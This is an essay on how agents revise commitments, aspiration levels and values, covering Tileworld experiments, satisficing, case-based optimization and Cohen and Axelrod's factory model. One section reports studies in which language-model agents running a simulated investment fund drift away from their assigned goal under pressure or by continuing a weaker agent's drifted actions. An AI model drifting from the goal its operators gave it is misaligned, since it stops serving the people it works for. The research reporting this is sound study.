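Some years before Schut and Wooldridge's experiments, Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, replicated Kinny and Georgeff's finding that commitment to a plan can improve an agent's performance. Pollack used a more complicated Tileworld than the original, which had given agents very little to deliberate about. Agents now also had to manage fuel, could build stockpiles of tiles, and scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination.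 The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, and the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change, but its advantage grew and then shrank as the world sped up. The difference was statistically significant except in the slowest and fastest worlds. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. As the world speeds up, ignoring them saves more time, but the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. In the fastest world, both agents failed at almost everything. Pollack also found that commitment stopped helping beyond a certain point.

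Pollack's cautious agents never performed best, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's did in fast-changing worlds when planning took no time. The two Tileworlds differ in several ways, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but planning time probably explains much of the disagreement. Frequent rethinking helps in a fast-changing world only if the agent can think quickly enough to use the result.

### Reconsidering when something relevant happens

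Bold and cautious agents both reconsider their plans on a schedule, but Cariani objects that the passage of time is a poor reason to reconsider. Reconsideration should depend on how the world or the agent has changed. An agent heading for a valuable hole shouldn't reconsider every time a trivial one appears, but it should when a far more valuable one does.

Schut and Wooldridge also tested an adaptive agent that estimates whether enough has changed to justify rethinking. It divides its average distance from all the squares on the grid by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If its target is closer than the result, it carries on. For example, with an average distance of 10 steps and two new holes, the result is 5, so the agent continues towards a hole 4 steps away but reconsiders if the hole is 7 steps away.

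When planning took no time, this agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Making fewer moves is an advantage if moving uses fuel, though the effectiveness score did not take this into account.

The adaptive agent became less committed to its plans as its world changed faster. It also became less committed as planning took longer, even though slow planning seems like a reason to replan less. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more happens in the world during a longer planning period, which makes replanning early more attractive.

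Cariani doubts that the rule measures the right things. It ignores what the holes are worth and how close the new ones actually are. It also makes an agent at the edge of the grid more committed than one in the middle, only because the edge is farther from everything else. A rule that compared the overall desirability of the old and new options would avoid these problems, but applying it would take nearly as much effort as full deliberation.

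Cariani instead proposes that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough in one respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. For instance, a traveller with a booked flight might ignore all other flights unless one is much cheaper or much faster. She can see price and duration at a glance, and can leave harder questions about connections and refunds until a flight stands out on one of those two measures. This rule would work in many settings besides Tileworld, but she would miss a flight that was slightly better in every respect.

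All of these agents ran in small artificial worlds, and the experiments are decades old, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for any particular threshold. They also tested only a mild kind of unpredictability. Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent had no information about where or when the next hole would appear, but they gave it the world's rate of change, and the underlying rates stayed fixed. Given the wrong rate, it would have reconsidered too often or too rarely, and its rule included no way to detect the error.

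### What Tileworld agents never revise

Every Tileworld agent has the final goal of scoring points throughout. When it abandons one hole for another, it changes an intermediate goal. The experimenters can compare policies by score because the score means the same thing before and after each change of plan. If an agent's final goal changed from scoring points to exploring the grid, its score would no longer measure how well it was achieving its own goal. The experiments therefore bear on how often an agent should revise its intermediate goals, but they can't settle whether it should ever revise its final ones.

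An agent can drastically change what it pursues without changing what it values. *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) describes an agent that wants, in order of priority, to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy. It believes that a PhD is incompatible with both wealth and happiness, so it pursues those two and makes the PhD goal inactive. If wealth became impossible, the agent would pursue the PhD and give up on happiness, because it would still rank the PhD higher. An observer might mistake this for a change in values.

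This agent recalculates its active goals at every step, which Bratman and colleagues say is too demanding for a real agent. It can also adopt or drop a goal outright, but the only condition for dropping a goal is that the agent has it. The model describes what happens after a goal is removed from the list, but not when it should be removed.

### Persistence and drift in language-model agents

More recent experiments test whether AI agents built on language models keep pursuing an assigned goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. The models then received news articles and emails that pushed them towards the opposite goal without ordering them to switch. The drift score measured how far the share of the budget spent on suitable stocks fell compared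 with a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models emphatically to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift in every case. In another test, the models first pursued a different goal as a temporary step, and they drifted more afterwards when that step had lasted longer. They were too slow to drop the temporary goal once it had served its purpose.

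Those models are now several generations old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that more recent ones largely stick to the goal under direct pressure in a similar trading simulation. But when they take over a record of actions by a weaker agent that has already drifted, they often continue the drift. This doesn't look like a considered revision of the goal. It may come from a tendency to repeat patterns, which Arike and colleagues had found grew as the record got longer and went together with drift. An override triggered only by new opportunities would not catch this failure, because it can occur without any change in the market. The agent would also have to check whether its recent actions still fit the goal it was given.

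## Raising and lowering the standard of what is good enough

An agent can change what it counts as success without changing its goals or plans. Suppose the runner recovers and enters a marathon hoping to finish in under four hours. She takes four hours and twenty minutes, and for the next race she aims for four hours and fifteen minutes. She still prefers every faster time to every slower one, but she now counts a slower time as good enough.

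The economist Herbert Simon brought such standards into the theory of choice in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He thought the standard models required more information and calculation than any real organism can manage. An agent with limited capacity can satisfice, which means taking an option that reaches its aspiration level rather than searching for the best one. Simon defined this level as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory", according to Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint of the paper. It reduces the range of possible results to successes and failures. The level usually rises when success comes easily and falls when it doesn't.

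Raising or lowering the standard is the mildest way of adapting what one wants to what one gets. The runner's utility function still ranks the possible finishing times as it did before, so changing her standard avoids the problem Schulz raised of comparing old and new utilities. Whether her times have improved does not depend on which standard she holds. But the standard still affects what she does, apart from how satisfied she feels, because it determines when she stops looking for a better training plan and when she treats a result as a reason to change something.

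### When settling is rational

In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. In a cafeteria line, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while an optimiser keeps looking until she reaches the end of the line or runs out of time, and then takes the best meal she has seen.

A subtler optimiser also weighs the effort and expense of searching, just as the runner had to weigh the effort of reviewing her training plan. If she is buying a house, she stops when the chance of finding a better one, multiplied by the gain, no longer justifies further viewings. A satisficer might stop at the same house because it was good enough, without needing to know the chance of finding a better one.

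Satisficing also differs from moderation, because it concerns how a person goes about getting what she wants, not how much she wants. Schmidtz points out that a satisficer may have wild ideas about what counts as satisfactory, such as becoming a millionaire by thirty, while an optimiser may need only modest means to be as satisfied as possible.

Schmidtz's case for satisficing rests on the fact that people have many goals. Time spent finding a house, for example, is time taken from the others. A person who wants her life as a whole to go well therefore has reason to limit how hard she tries in each part of it. She can limit how much she puts into the search, by looking for a month and taking the best house she has found, or she can limit what she insists on, by taking the first house that is good enough. Schmidtz suspects that limiting what she insists on works better when she knows exactly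 what she wants, and that optimising works better when she knows a lot about what is available. An acquaintance of his listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to take the first that had 85 per cent of them. He bought the first one he saw, because it met that standard.

A defender of optimising could reply that this is just optimising that takes into account the time and effort of searching. Schmidtz responds with the example of buying toothpaste. To work out exactly when trying another brand stops being worthwhile, a shopper would have to know how likely she is to find a better one, and gathering that information would take more effort than toothpaste is worth. If she settles for a rough idea of when to stop, she is satisficing in her search for a stopping point.

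Schmidtz also sets a limit on satisficing. Suppose a seller receives two offers for her house at the same time, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000, and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so she can't justify choosing the smaller on that ground. The philosopher Michael Slote holds that she could rationally take it anyway. Schmidtz disagrees, because whatever makes the larger offer better is also a reason to choose it. An aspiration level can justify not looking for a better option, but it can't justify turning down one that is already available. This seems right, and it keeps satisficing within means-ends rationality, because the whole value of satisficing then lies in what it saves for the agent's other goals.

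The same reasoning applies to raising or lowering the standard. A buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may conclude that she was too pessimistic about the market, raise her standard and keep looking. Another buyer, who meant to spend a month finding the best house, may be so disappointed after two weeks that he takes the first one that meets his "plummeting aspiration level". Both have learned something about what is available without changing what they like in a house.

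### How far people move their standards

Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about how people respond to success and failure. According to control theory, a student who has read fewer pages than she planned notices she is behind and sets herself more for tomorrow, while a student who is ahead eases off. According to social cognitive theory, success makes people more confident, so they aim higher, and failure makes them less confident, so they aim lower.

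Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?* and found that people generally raised or at least kept their goals after success and lowered them after failure. Across 29 estimates, the correlation between the gap (performance minus goal) and the goal revision that followed averaged r = .51 (95 per cent confidence interval .40 to .61), and every estimate was positive. The correlation was .54 in studies of success alone and .43 in studies of failure alone. In a direct comparison, people revised their goals significantly less after failure than after success.

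An r of .51 describes how closely the size of the revision follows the size of the gap, not the percentage of the gap that people close. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. Many of the studies measured the revision as the new goal minus the old one, so the old goal enters both the gap and the revision with a minus sign. Someone who carelessly sets a very high goal on Monday and a normal one on Tuesday will show a shortfall followed by a downward revision, even if the shortfall didn't influence her. But arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. In one of the experiments in the review, Tolli and Schmidt manipulated the feedback that people received on an anagram task. Positive feedback made them more confident, and more confident people raised their goals.

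People also respond more strongly to the gap between their goal and their performance when they can see both. The correlation was higher in studies that showed participants both than in studies that showed them only their performance. People lowered their goals less after failure when the goal was important to them, and athletes were more likely to lower theirs in the second half of a season than in the first.

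The main exception, which supports control theory, occurs when successive goals add up to a fixed total. Falling short of one goal is then a reason to raise the next. Suppose a student has to summarise 70 pages in ten days, so she plans seven a day. If she manages only three on the first day, she needs about 7.4 a day for the remaining nine days. If she manages ten, she needs only about 6.7. In an early study of such goals, many students who missed the grade they wanted on one exam aimed higher on the next. They also lowered their goal for the whole course, but usually only after failing repeatedly. Few studies have looked at goals of this kind, so the pattern in the meta-analysis mostly describes goals that don't add up to a total.

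### A realistic and ambitious agent

People tend to move their standards towards their results, but that doesn't show that they gain by it. A worker who lowers her standard after every disappointment may end up content with a job far worse than one she could have had. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) shows how an agent can adjust its standard and still end up with the best option.

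Their agent knows no probabilities. It remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem, what it did and what resulted. When it faces a new problem, it scores each option by the results that option gave before, and gives more weight to results from similar problems. If it faces the same problem again and again, all the weights are equal and the score becomes:

score(a) = Σ (x − H) = K × (X − H)

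Here the x's are the past results of option a, H is the current aspiration level, K is the number of times the agent has chosen a, and X is the average of those results. The agent picks the option with the highest score. An option the agent has never tried scores 0, so the agent stays with an option that has averaged above H and tries a new one once every option it has tried has averaged below H.

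The level changes by two rules. The "realistic" rule moves it towards the best average result of any option so far, X*:

new H = α × old H + (1 − α) × X*

α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α makes the level move faster. An "ambitious" agent either starts with a very high level or occasionally ignores the realistic rule and sets its level at X* + h, where h is a fixed positive amount.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved two theorems about such an agent. Both apply when there are finitely many options, each option's payoffs come from a fixed distribution with a finite mean and variance, and each payoff is independent of everything that happened before. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines.

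1. For any set of payoff distributions and any probability short of certainty, there is a starting level high enough that, with at least that probability, the agent ends up choosing only options with the highest expected utility.
2. If the agent keeps pushing its level above the best average for ever, but does so in a smaller and smaller share of periods, it ends up choosing only those options with probability 1, whatever the distributions and whatever level it starts from.

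"Ends up choosing only" means that the share of the agent's choices that are among the best options approaches 100 per cent. The agent may still occasionally choose worse options, and under the conditions of the second theorem it never stops doing so entirely.

### Two arms and two starting levels

Suppose arm A always pays 1 and arm B always pays 2. The agent tries A first, and its level moves halfway towards the best average each round, so α is 0.5.

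| Round | Level from 0.5 | Scores of A and B | Choice | Level from 5 | Scores of A and B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0, 0 | A | 5 | 0, 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25, 0 | A | 3 | −2, 0 | B |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.25, 0 | A | 2.5 | −1.5, −0.5 | B |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.19, 0 | A | 2.25 | −1.25, −0.5 | B |
| 5 | 0.96875 | 0.125, 0 | A | 2.125 | −1.125, −0.375 | B |

The agent that starts at 0.5 finds A satisfactory. Its level rises towards 1 but never exceeds it, so A's score stays above 0 and the agent never tries B. The agent that starts at 5 finds A disappointing and tries B, which also disappoints it, but less. As its level falls towards 2, its disappointment with B shrinks towards 0, while A remains about 1 short. From the second round on, it always chooses B.

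The agent that got stuck can escape if it occasionally sets its level above its best average. Suppose that in round 10 it sets its level at 1.5, which is 0.5 above its best average. It has chosen A nine times, so A now scores 9 × (1 − 1.5) = −4.5, and the agent tries B. In round 11 its level is 1.75 and B scores 0.25, so it stays with B.

This kind of ambition can lower the agent's payoff. If the agent does the same thing in round 100, its level jumps to 2.5. It has chosen B 90 times by then, so B scores −45 and A scores −13.5, and the agent goes back to A. Two rounds later its level has fallen enough for B to score higher again. The agent has lost two units of payoff by checking an option it had already tried nine times. If it did this every ten rounds, the losses would never become negligible, so the ambitious periods have to become rare.

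### Why the theorems hold

Real payoffs vary, so one try of an option may be misleading. Before the level settles, the agent has to try every option often enough for the average payoffs to come close to the true means.

When the level is so high that every option falls short, an option's score drops each time the agent chooses it, so the agent keeps switching to whichever option now has the highest score. If the level stayed at 5 in the example, A would fall short by 4 and B by 3 each time, so the agent would choose A about three times for every four times it chose B. But the realistic rule lowers the level to the mean of the best option, which then falls short by almost nothing, while the others still fall short by a definite amount. Each further try of an inferior option lowers its score a lot, so the agent returns to it more and more rarely.

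The starting level may have to be enormous. If the level moves halfway to the best average each round, every extra round of experimenting doubles the starting level that the proof requires. No single starting level is high enough for every problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler write that it is "more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations", and repeated ambition avoids both difficulties because it sends the agent back to every option infinitely often.

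The agent needs to be both realistic and ambitious. If it is only realistic, it may stick forever with whatever it happened to try first. If it sets a very high standard and never lowers it, all its options look about equally bad. For example, with a standard fixed at 100, option A falls short by 99 and option B by 98, so the agent chooses them almost equally often.

Two details of the model look odd but matter. The agent chooses by total score but adjusts its level by averages. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this with a diner who recommends the best restaurant in town to a guest but eats elsewhere himself because he went there yesterday. If the agent also chose by averages, it might never return to a good option that had a few bad results early on. The agent also judges its old results by its new level, as a runner might decide that last year's time was respectable after all. If it kept its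 original judgments instead, an early disappointment under a very high level could make it avoid the best option permanently, and the first theorem would fail, though the second would still hold.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent also has an advantage over an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, whose prior beliefs may leave out the true distribution, because it has no prior beliefs about the payoffs. But the theorems don't show how long the learning takes, and they guarantee success only in a problem that repeats unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler designed their general theory for novel situations, where an agent cannot list the possible states of the world in advance. For these situations, they offer the two rules as sensible habits, without a proof.

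### Similar options and changing payoffs

In the basic model, trying one option teaches the agent nothing about the others, although it often should. A seller who has tried a price of $20 has a good idea of what would happen at $20.01. Gilboa and Schmeidler expected a comparable result to hold if the agent also drew on its experience with similar options. Guerdjikova (2008), in *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*, showed that in general it does not. If similarity is a concave function of the distance between options, falling slowly at first and then faster, the agent ends up choosing only options at the ends of the range.

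For example, suppose a low price and a high price each bring a profit of 0, a middle price brings 2, and the seller's level has settled at 2. Results at either end count 0.6 towards the middle price's score and nothing towards the other end's. After ten tries at each end, both ends score 10 × (0 − 2) = −20. The middle price has never fallen short of 2 itself, but the results at the two ends bring its score to 0.6 × (−20 − 20) = −24. So the seller keeps choosing the ends, although the middle price is the best and the seller has already seen its profit. If results at the ends counted only 0.4, the middle price would score −16 and the seller would choose it.

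Guerdjikova found that a similarity function with convex regions, where similarity drops off quickly, can restore the result when combined with a modified rule for adjusting the level. An earlier working paper, *A note on case-based optimization with a non-degenerate similarity function* (Guerdjikova, 2004), reported that a sufficiently fine similarity function brings the agent arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour. The agent therefore has to judge correctly how far its experience carries over. That judgement is itself a kind of model of the world, and it can be wrong.

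Changing payoffs are a more serious problem for an agent in an unpredictable world. Suppose the agent in the two-arm example has chosen B a hundred times and A once when B suddenly stops paying anything. B's lifetime average stays above A's until B has paid nothing a hundred more times, and for most of that time the agent keeps choosing B and returns to A only occasionally. Its level falls with B's lifetime average, but after B has paid nothing 50 times that average is still about 1.33, so A, which pays 1, falls short of the level. Occasionally raising the level would make the agent check A, but the theorem requires those checks to become rare. An agent that expects change has to keep making them and accept the payoff it regularly loses, much as a cautious Tileworld agent accepts the time it spends replanning.

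### High standards that narrow the search

In this model, a high starting level makes an agent explore more. Experiments with people have also found the opposite. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* describes four studies in which participants played a manager investing in one of three platforms each round. In the stable version, the game lasted 50 rounds and the platforms paid $25, $20 and $15 on average, varying by up to $10. Participants didn't know these figures. The experimenters told some to beat a previous manager who had earned $25 a round, and others to beat one who had earned $20.

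Those with the higher target chose the best platform in 29.1 rounds on average, compared with 26.3 for the others, and the worst platform in 7.9 rounds, compared with 9.9. They explored less, and when they did explore, they were slightly less likely to try the worst platform. They also earned a little more, $1,108 compared with $1,083.

The paper's explanation is that a high standard makes feedback clearer. Suppose one arm pays between 0.5 and 1.5 and another between 0 and 1, with all amounts in each range equally likely. With a standard of 1, the better arm succeeds half the time and the worse arm never does. With a standard of 0.75, they succeed 75 and 25 per cent of the time. Someone who tries each arm three times and then picks the one with more successes, choosing at random if they tie, will pick the worse arm 6 per cent of the time with the higher standard and about 10 per cent with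 the lower one. The explanation requires people to think in terms of success and failure, which they often seem to do. In *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, Hudja and Woods found that the great majority of their subjects were best described by either reinforcement learning or a rough policy of staying after a win and switching after a loss.

Clear feedback becomes a handicap when the environment changes. In the second study, the worst platform became the best after round 30, and the other two each dropped by $5. Over the next 20 rounds, participants with the higher target chose the new best platform 5.0 times on average, compared with 7.5 for the others, and they earned less. In the third study, which had a longer game, participants with the higher target eventually caught up. They chose the new best platform 13.8 times in the last 20 rounds, compared with 10.1 for the others.

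Danwitz and von Helversen's conference poster, *Impact of the Aspiration Level in Exploration Scenarios*, reports a different pattern. All participants needed the same number of points for a good result, but some played in a rich environment and others in a poor one. Those in the poor environment, where the standard was hard to reach, switched between options significantly more. Performance was best when the standard was of medium difficulty.

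The results may conflict less than they seem to. A target of $25 matched the mean of the best platform, so it separated that platform from the rest. When a standard is above everything on offer, every option fails, so failure doesn't help anyone tell the options apart and only gives them a reason to keep looking. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent starts in that position, and Danwitz and von Helversen's participants in the poor environment may have been close to it. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* acknowledges that its findings may not hold for extremely high targets. It also cites a review of research on firms in which only a little over half the studies found that falling short of aspirations led to more search.

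In the fourth study, the worst platform rose from $15 to $30 and the other two stayed the same. Participants with the higher target chose the new best platform only 3.3 times after the change, compared with 5.0 times in the second study, where their old favourite had got worse. In the fourth study the old favourite still paid $25 on average, so its results gave them no reason to try another platform. The comparison between the two studies is weaker because the experimenters did not randomly assign people to them.

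## Letting surprise change what is valued

Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent raises and lowers its standard but keeps wanting the same thing. *Coping with Complexity* (1984), by the political scientists Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod, models an agent that comes to value something new for its own sake and, as a result, can end up with more of what it originally wanted.

March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, pointed out that a rational choice involves two guesses, one about its consequences and one about the agent's future preferences. Cohen and Axelrod's model links the two by changing the agent's preferences when it guesses wrong about consequences.

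### A factory with a hidden loss

A factory manager repeatedly decides how many hours of labour to give to production and how many to maintenance. She wants as much output as possible, and believes that x hours of production labour will yield

believed output = −x² + b̂x

Output rises with production hours up to a point, then falls. The manager takes the shape of this curve for granted and estimates only b̂, the productivity of labour. The curve peaks at x = b̂/2, so she chooses that many hours.

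The factory's true output is

y = −x² + bx + c

where c is a negative number, because somebody is stealing from the factory and she doesn't know it. The thief takes the same amount whatever she does, so the theft shouldn't affect her choice. The best number of hours is b/2 with or without it.

But her model has no place for a fixed loss. After each round she picks the value of b̂ that would explain the output she has just seen:

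new b̂ = y/x + x = b + c/x

She has mistaken the loss from theft for low labour productivity. If the thief takes 800 units and she used 40 hours of labour, she underestimates its productivity by 800 ÷ 40 = 20 units per hour.

### How experience confirms the mistake

Suppose b is 100 and c is −800. Output then peaks at 1,700 units with 50 hours of production labour. The manager starts with 60 hours and gets 1,600 units, so she sets b̂ to 86.7 and cuts production labour to 43.3 hours. After that round she lowers b̂ to 81.5 and production labour to 40.8 hours, and she soon settles at 40 hours.

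With 40 hours, her estimate is 80, so she expects −1,600 + 3,200 = 1,600 units, and she gets exactly 1,600. She believes a 41st hour would reduce output to 1,599. It would actually raise output to 1,619, but she can't learn this from what she sees at 40 hours.

She comes to rest where her choice and her estimate agree, which means that x = b̂/2 and b̂ = b + c/x both hold. Together they give

2x² − bx − c = 0

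With these numbers the solutions are 10 and 40 hours. If she starts anywhere above 10 hours, she moves to 40. If she starts below 10, she cuts her labour further each time until the model breaks down. If the theft is greater than b²/8, or 1,250 units here, the equation has no solution and she never settles.

Her arithmetic is correct, and more experience can't help her, because each round at 40 hours confirms her estimate. March's essay opens with a student who asked, after a lecture on decision theory, whether its procedures might make people's decisions worse. In her case they do, at least compared with a manager who gives production 50 hours out of habit, without calculating.

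### The rule that changes her values

Now suppose that the manager can come to care about production labour for its own sake. Her utility becomes

U = y + wx

where w is the value she places on an hour of production labour, apart from what it produces. At first w is 0. For any w, she now chooses x = (b̂ + w)/2.

Strohmaier and Messerli quote Cohen and Axelrod's definition of surprise as the utility an agent experiences from an action minus the utility it expected. The manager knows how many hours she will use, so wx is the same in her expected and experienced utility, and her surprise D is actual output minus expected output. Liking labour more therefore can't by itself give her a pleasant surprise.

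After each round from the second on, w changes by this rule:

new w = old w + ((x − previous x) ÷ |x|) × (D ÷ x)

The first factor is the change in hours as a share of present hours, and the second is the surprise per hour. If she has cut labour and output is worse than she expected, both factors are negative, so their product is positive and she comes to value labour more. She also values it more if she has added labour and output is better than she expected. She values it less if she has added labour and is disappointed, or has cut it and is pleased.

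Starting again from 60 hours, she cuts labour to 43.3, expects 1,878 units and gets 1,656. The cut is 38.5 per cent of the new hours, and the surprise is −5.13 units per hour, so w rises to 0.385 × 5.13 = 1.97. In the next round she uses 41.8 hours, whereas a manager with fixed goals would have used 40.8. Output is again below what she expected, but by only 29 units and after a small cut, so w rises by 0.03. She settles at 41.3 hours and 1,625 units.

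Substituting the belief rule into the rule for w shows why it moves this way:

change in w = |c| × (x − previous x)² ÷ (x² × previous x)

As long as b stays the same and the hours are positive, this can't be negative. Any change in hours makes her value labour more, and a large change has a much larger effect than a small one. Since the theft makes her underestimate labour, a higher w corrects the error. The ideal w is 2|c|/b, or 16 here, and with it she would choose exactly 50 hours.

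| Starting hours | Final w | Final hours | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 43.9 | 1,663 |
| 40 | 0 | 40.0 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 40.4 | 1,608 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 41.3 | 1,625 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 47.0 | 1,691 |
| 200 | 41.0 | 64.2 | 1,497 |

If her goals were fixed, she would finish at 40 hours and 1,600 units from each of these starts. When her values can change, she does best if her first guess is badly wrong, because she then makes a large correction and gets a large surprise. If she starts at 40 hours, she gets no surprise and gains nothing. Even if she starts at the ideal 50 hours, she gains almost nothing, because she immediately moves to 42.

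Some of the starting points are unrealistic for a factory. Starting with 100 hours of production labour gives an output of −800 units in the first round. Starting with 90 hours gives 100 units in the first round and 1,679 in the end. When she starts with 200 hours, the correction is so large that w overshoots, and she finishes worse off than if her goals had stayed fixed.

### Larger losses and other hidden factors

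For starts from 20 to 160 hours and thefts from about 170 to 670 units, the manager whose values change always produces at least as much in the end as the one whose goals are fixed. For a start at 200 hours, the manager whose values change produces less for every theft in that range.

The larger the theft, the more a manager with fixed goals loses by her mistake. When the thief takes 200 units, she ends up only 4.4 units short of the best possible output, and if she starts at 100 hours and lets her values change, she recovers 3.4 of them. When the thief takes 1,200, she ends up 400 units short, and changing values recover 391. When the thief takes 1,300, which is past the limit of 1,250, a manager with fixed goals who starts at 100 hours keeps cutting labour until her formula gives a negative number of hours. With changing values, she settles at about 47 hours and 1,190 units.

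The rule also works for some other hidden factors. Suppose the factory has an unnoticed gain of 800 units instead of a loss. With fixed goals, the manager uses 57 hours, which is too many, and gets 3,251 units of a possible 3,300. With changing values and a start at 100 hours, w falls to −5.8 and output reaches 3,280. Or suppose the thief takes a fifth of whatever the factory produces. With fixed goals, the manager uses 44.4 hours and gets 1,975 units of a possible 2,000. With changing values and a start at 100 hours, the manager ends up using exactly 50 hours and gets all 2,000.

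There is a general reason for this. When she has settled with w at 0, she believes that a little more labour would make no difference. In fact it would raise output if, and only if, her estimate of labour's productivity rises when she uses more labour, which is exactly when the rule raises w. So w responds to a slope that is zero in her model, without any information about what the model has left out. But this reasoning holds only near the point where she settles, and it does not determine how large the change in w should be.

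### Better by the old goal and the new one

Almost any change looks good when judged by the new goals alone. Cohen and Axelrod count a change as an improvement only if the agent does better by both the old utility function and the new one.

If the manager starts at 100 hours, she passes. Her choice is better by her old goal because it produces 1,691 units, against 1,600 from the 40 hours she would otherwise have settled on. It is also better by her new goal, which adds 11.03 for each hour of production labour and makes her choice worth about 2,210 and the 40 hours worth 2,041. If she starts at 200 hours, she is delighted with her choice, which is worth 4,128 by her new goal against 3,238 for the alternative, but she fails because output has fallen to 1,497.

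This standard does not require comparing values across the two utility functions, so it avoids the common-scale problem that Schulz raised. It also rules out a manager who merely learns to like what she has. But it is demanding and leaves many real changes undecided, because someone who swaps one passion for another usually does worse when judged by the old one.

The goal-preservation argument assumes that the agent has an adequate model of the world, which the manager lacks. Suppose somebody offers the manager, who now works 40 hours, the chance to raise w from 0 to 2. By her own estimate, she would then work 41 hours and produce 1,599 units, one fewer than now, so she should refuse. But accepting would actually raise output by 19 units.

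### Surprise, drag and context

Cohen and Axelrod set three conditions for a useful rule of this kind, one of which is that surprise has to drive the change. Unlike an accurate forecast, a surprise gives the manager a reason to change, because it is evidence that her beliefs are wrong. If w rose whenever output was high, she would become more attached to whatever she was doing in a good year.

There also has to be some drag, so that one change in values doesn't set off an endless series of others. The factory model creates it by multiplying the surprise by the change in hours. Both shrink as she settles, so w soon stops moving. Day's *On Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing* describes what can happen without drag. A consumer splits her income between two goods, and the share she wants to spend on one of them rises in proportion to how much of it she consumed last time. If each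 unit makes her want 1.1 units next time, her consumption grows by 10 per cent each period until it takes up her whole income, while if it makes her want only 0.9, she eventually gives the good up completely.

Other theorists have defended restraint for different reasons: rethinking preferences takes effort, some preferences are the product of months of thought, and long-term plans depend on them. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss models by Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff in which one preference has already changed and the agent must adjust the others to fit it with as little disruption as possible. These models explain how a change in one preference should affect the rest, but not what causes the first change, which Cohen and Axelrod's model does explain.

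The effect of a surprise must also depend on how she has changed her hours. A disappointment after cutting labour is a reason to value labour more, and the same disappointment after adding labour is a reason to value it less. If she hasn't changed her hours, even an enormous surprise does not change w, because it carries no information about whether more labour would help.

### Samuel's checkers program

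In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that needed all of these safeguards. It scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent. As a game went on, it compared its first score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead from a later one. If the later score was higher, it had undervalued the earlier position, so it gave more weight to the features that had counted in that position's favour. The gap between the two scores corresponds to the manager's surprise.

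Samuel tested it by having two versions play each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. When Alpha had lost or fallen behind in several games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck.

Alpha won 16 of its first 28 games and lost 12, but its learning was erratic. At least 20 different features held the top weight at some point. One cause was that when an opponent blundered, the position improved for reasons unrelated to the quality of Alpha's earlier judgement, yet Alpha credited the improvement to the features it had been relying on. Samuel made it respond less drastically to pleasant surprises. He also slowed the turnover of features by bringing in a new one every 32 moves instead of every 8.

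In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and its weights were much steadier. The two series aren't strictly comparable, since Samuel chose better starting features for the later one and Beta adopted Alpha's weights less often, partly because of a programming error.

The comparison with the factory is limited, though. Samuel fixed the program's weight on piece advantage because it helped to define the task. The other weights were guesses about what leads to winning. The program is therefore good evidence that an agent can gain by revising what it treats as desirable along the way, but not that it can gain by revising its final goal.

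### Is w a value or a rule of thumb?

The same doubt applies to the manager. She may not have acquired a new final goal, and w may be only a rule of thumb for using a few more hours than she thinks she should. Designers of learning agents sometimes similarly reward an intermediate step. As long as she doesn't know about the theft, she would make the same choices under either interpretation.

They differ when she learns the truth. Suppose she has settled at 47 hours with w at 11.03, and the police then catch the thief's accomplice, who tells her how much is disappearing each round. The theft continues, but she now knows that b is 100 and c is −800. If w was a rule of thumb, she no longer needs it, so she drops it, moves to 50 hours and gets 1,700 units.

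If she values production labour for its own sake, the information gives her no reason to stop. She chooses (100 + 11.03)/2 = 55.5 hours and gets 1,670 units, 21 fewer than she produced before she had the information. Her new value made up for a mistake, and once she has corrected the mistake, it reduces her output. Judged by her original goal, a rule of thumb does at least as well as a new value at every stage and better at the end.

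In Cohen and Axelrod's model, w is a value because it enters her utility directly. Even at 47 hours, she is deliberately giving up output. She estimates that 41.5 hours would yield about 30 more units, but she keeps the extra hours because she likes them. The new value would have an advantage over a rule of thumb only if people found it easier to keep to something they care about than to an unexplained correction that contradicts their own calculations. That may well be true, but the model cannot show it.

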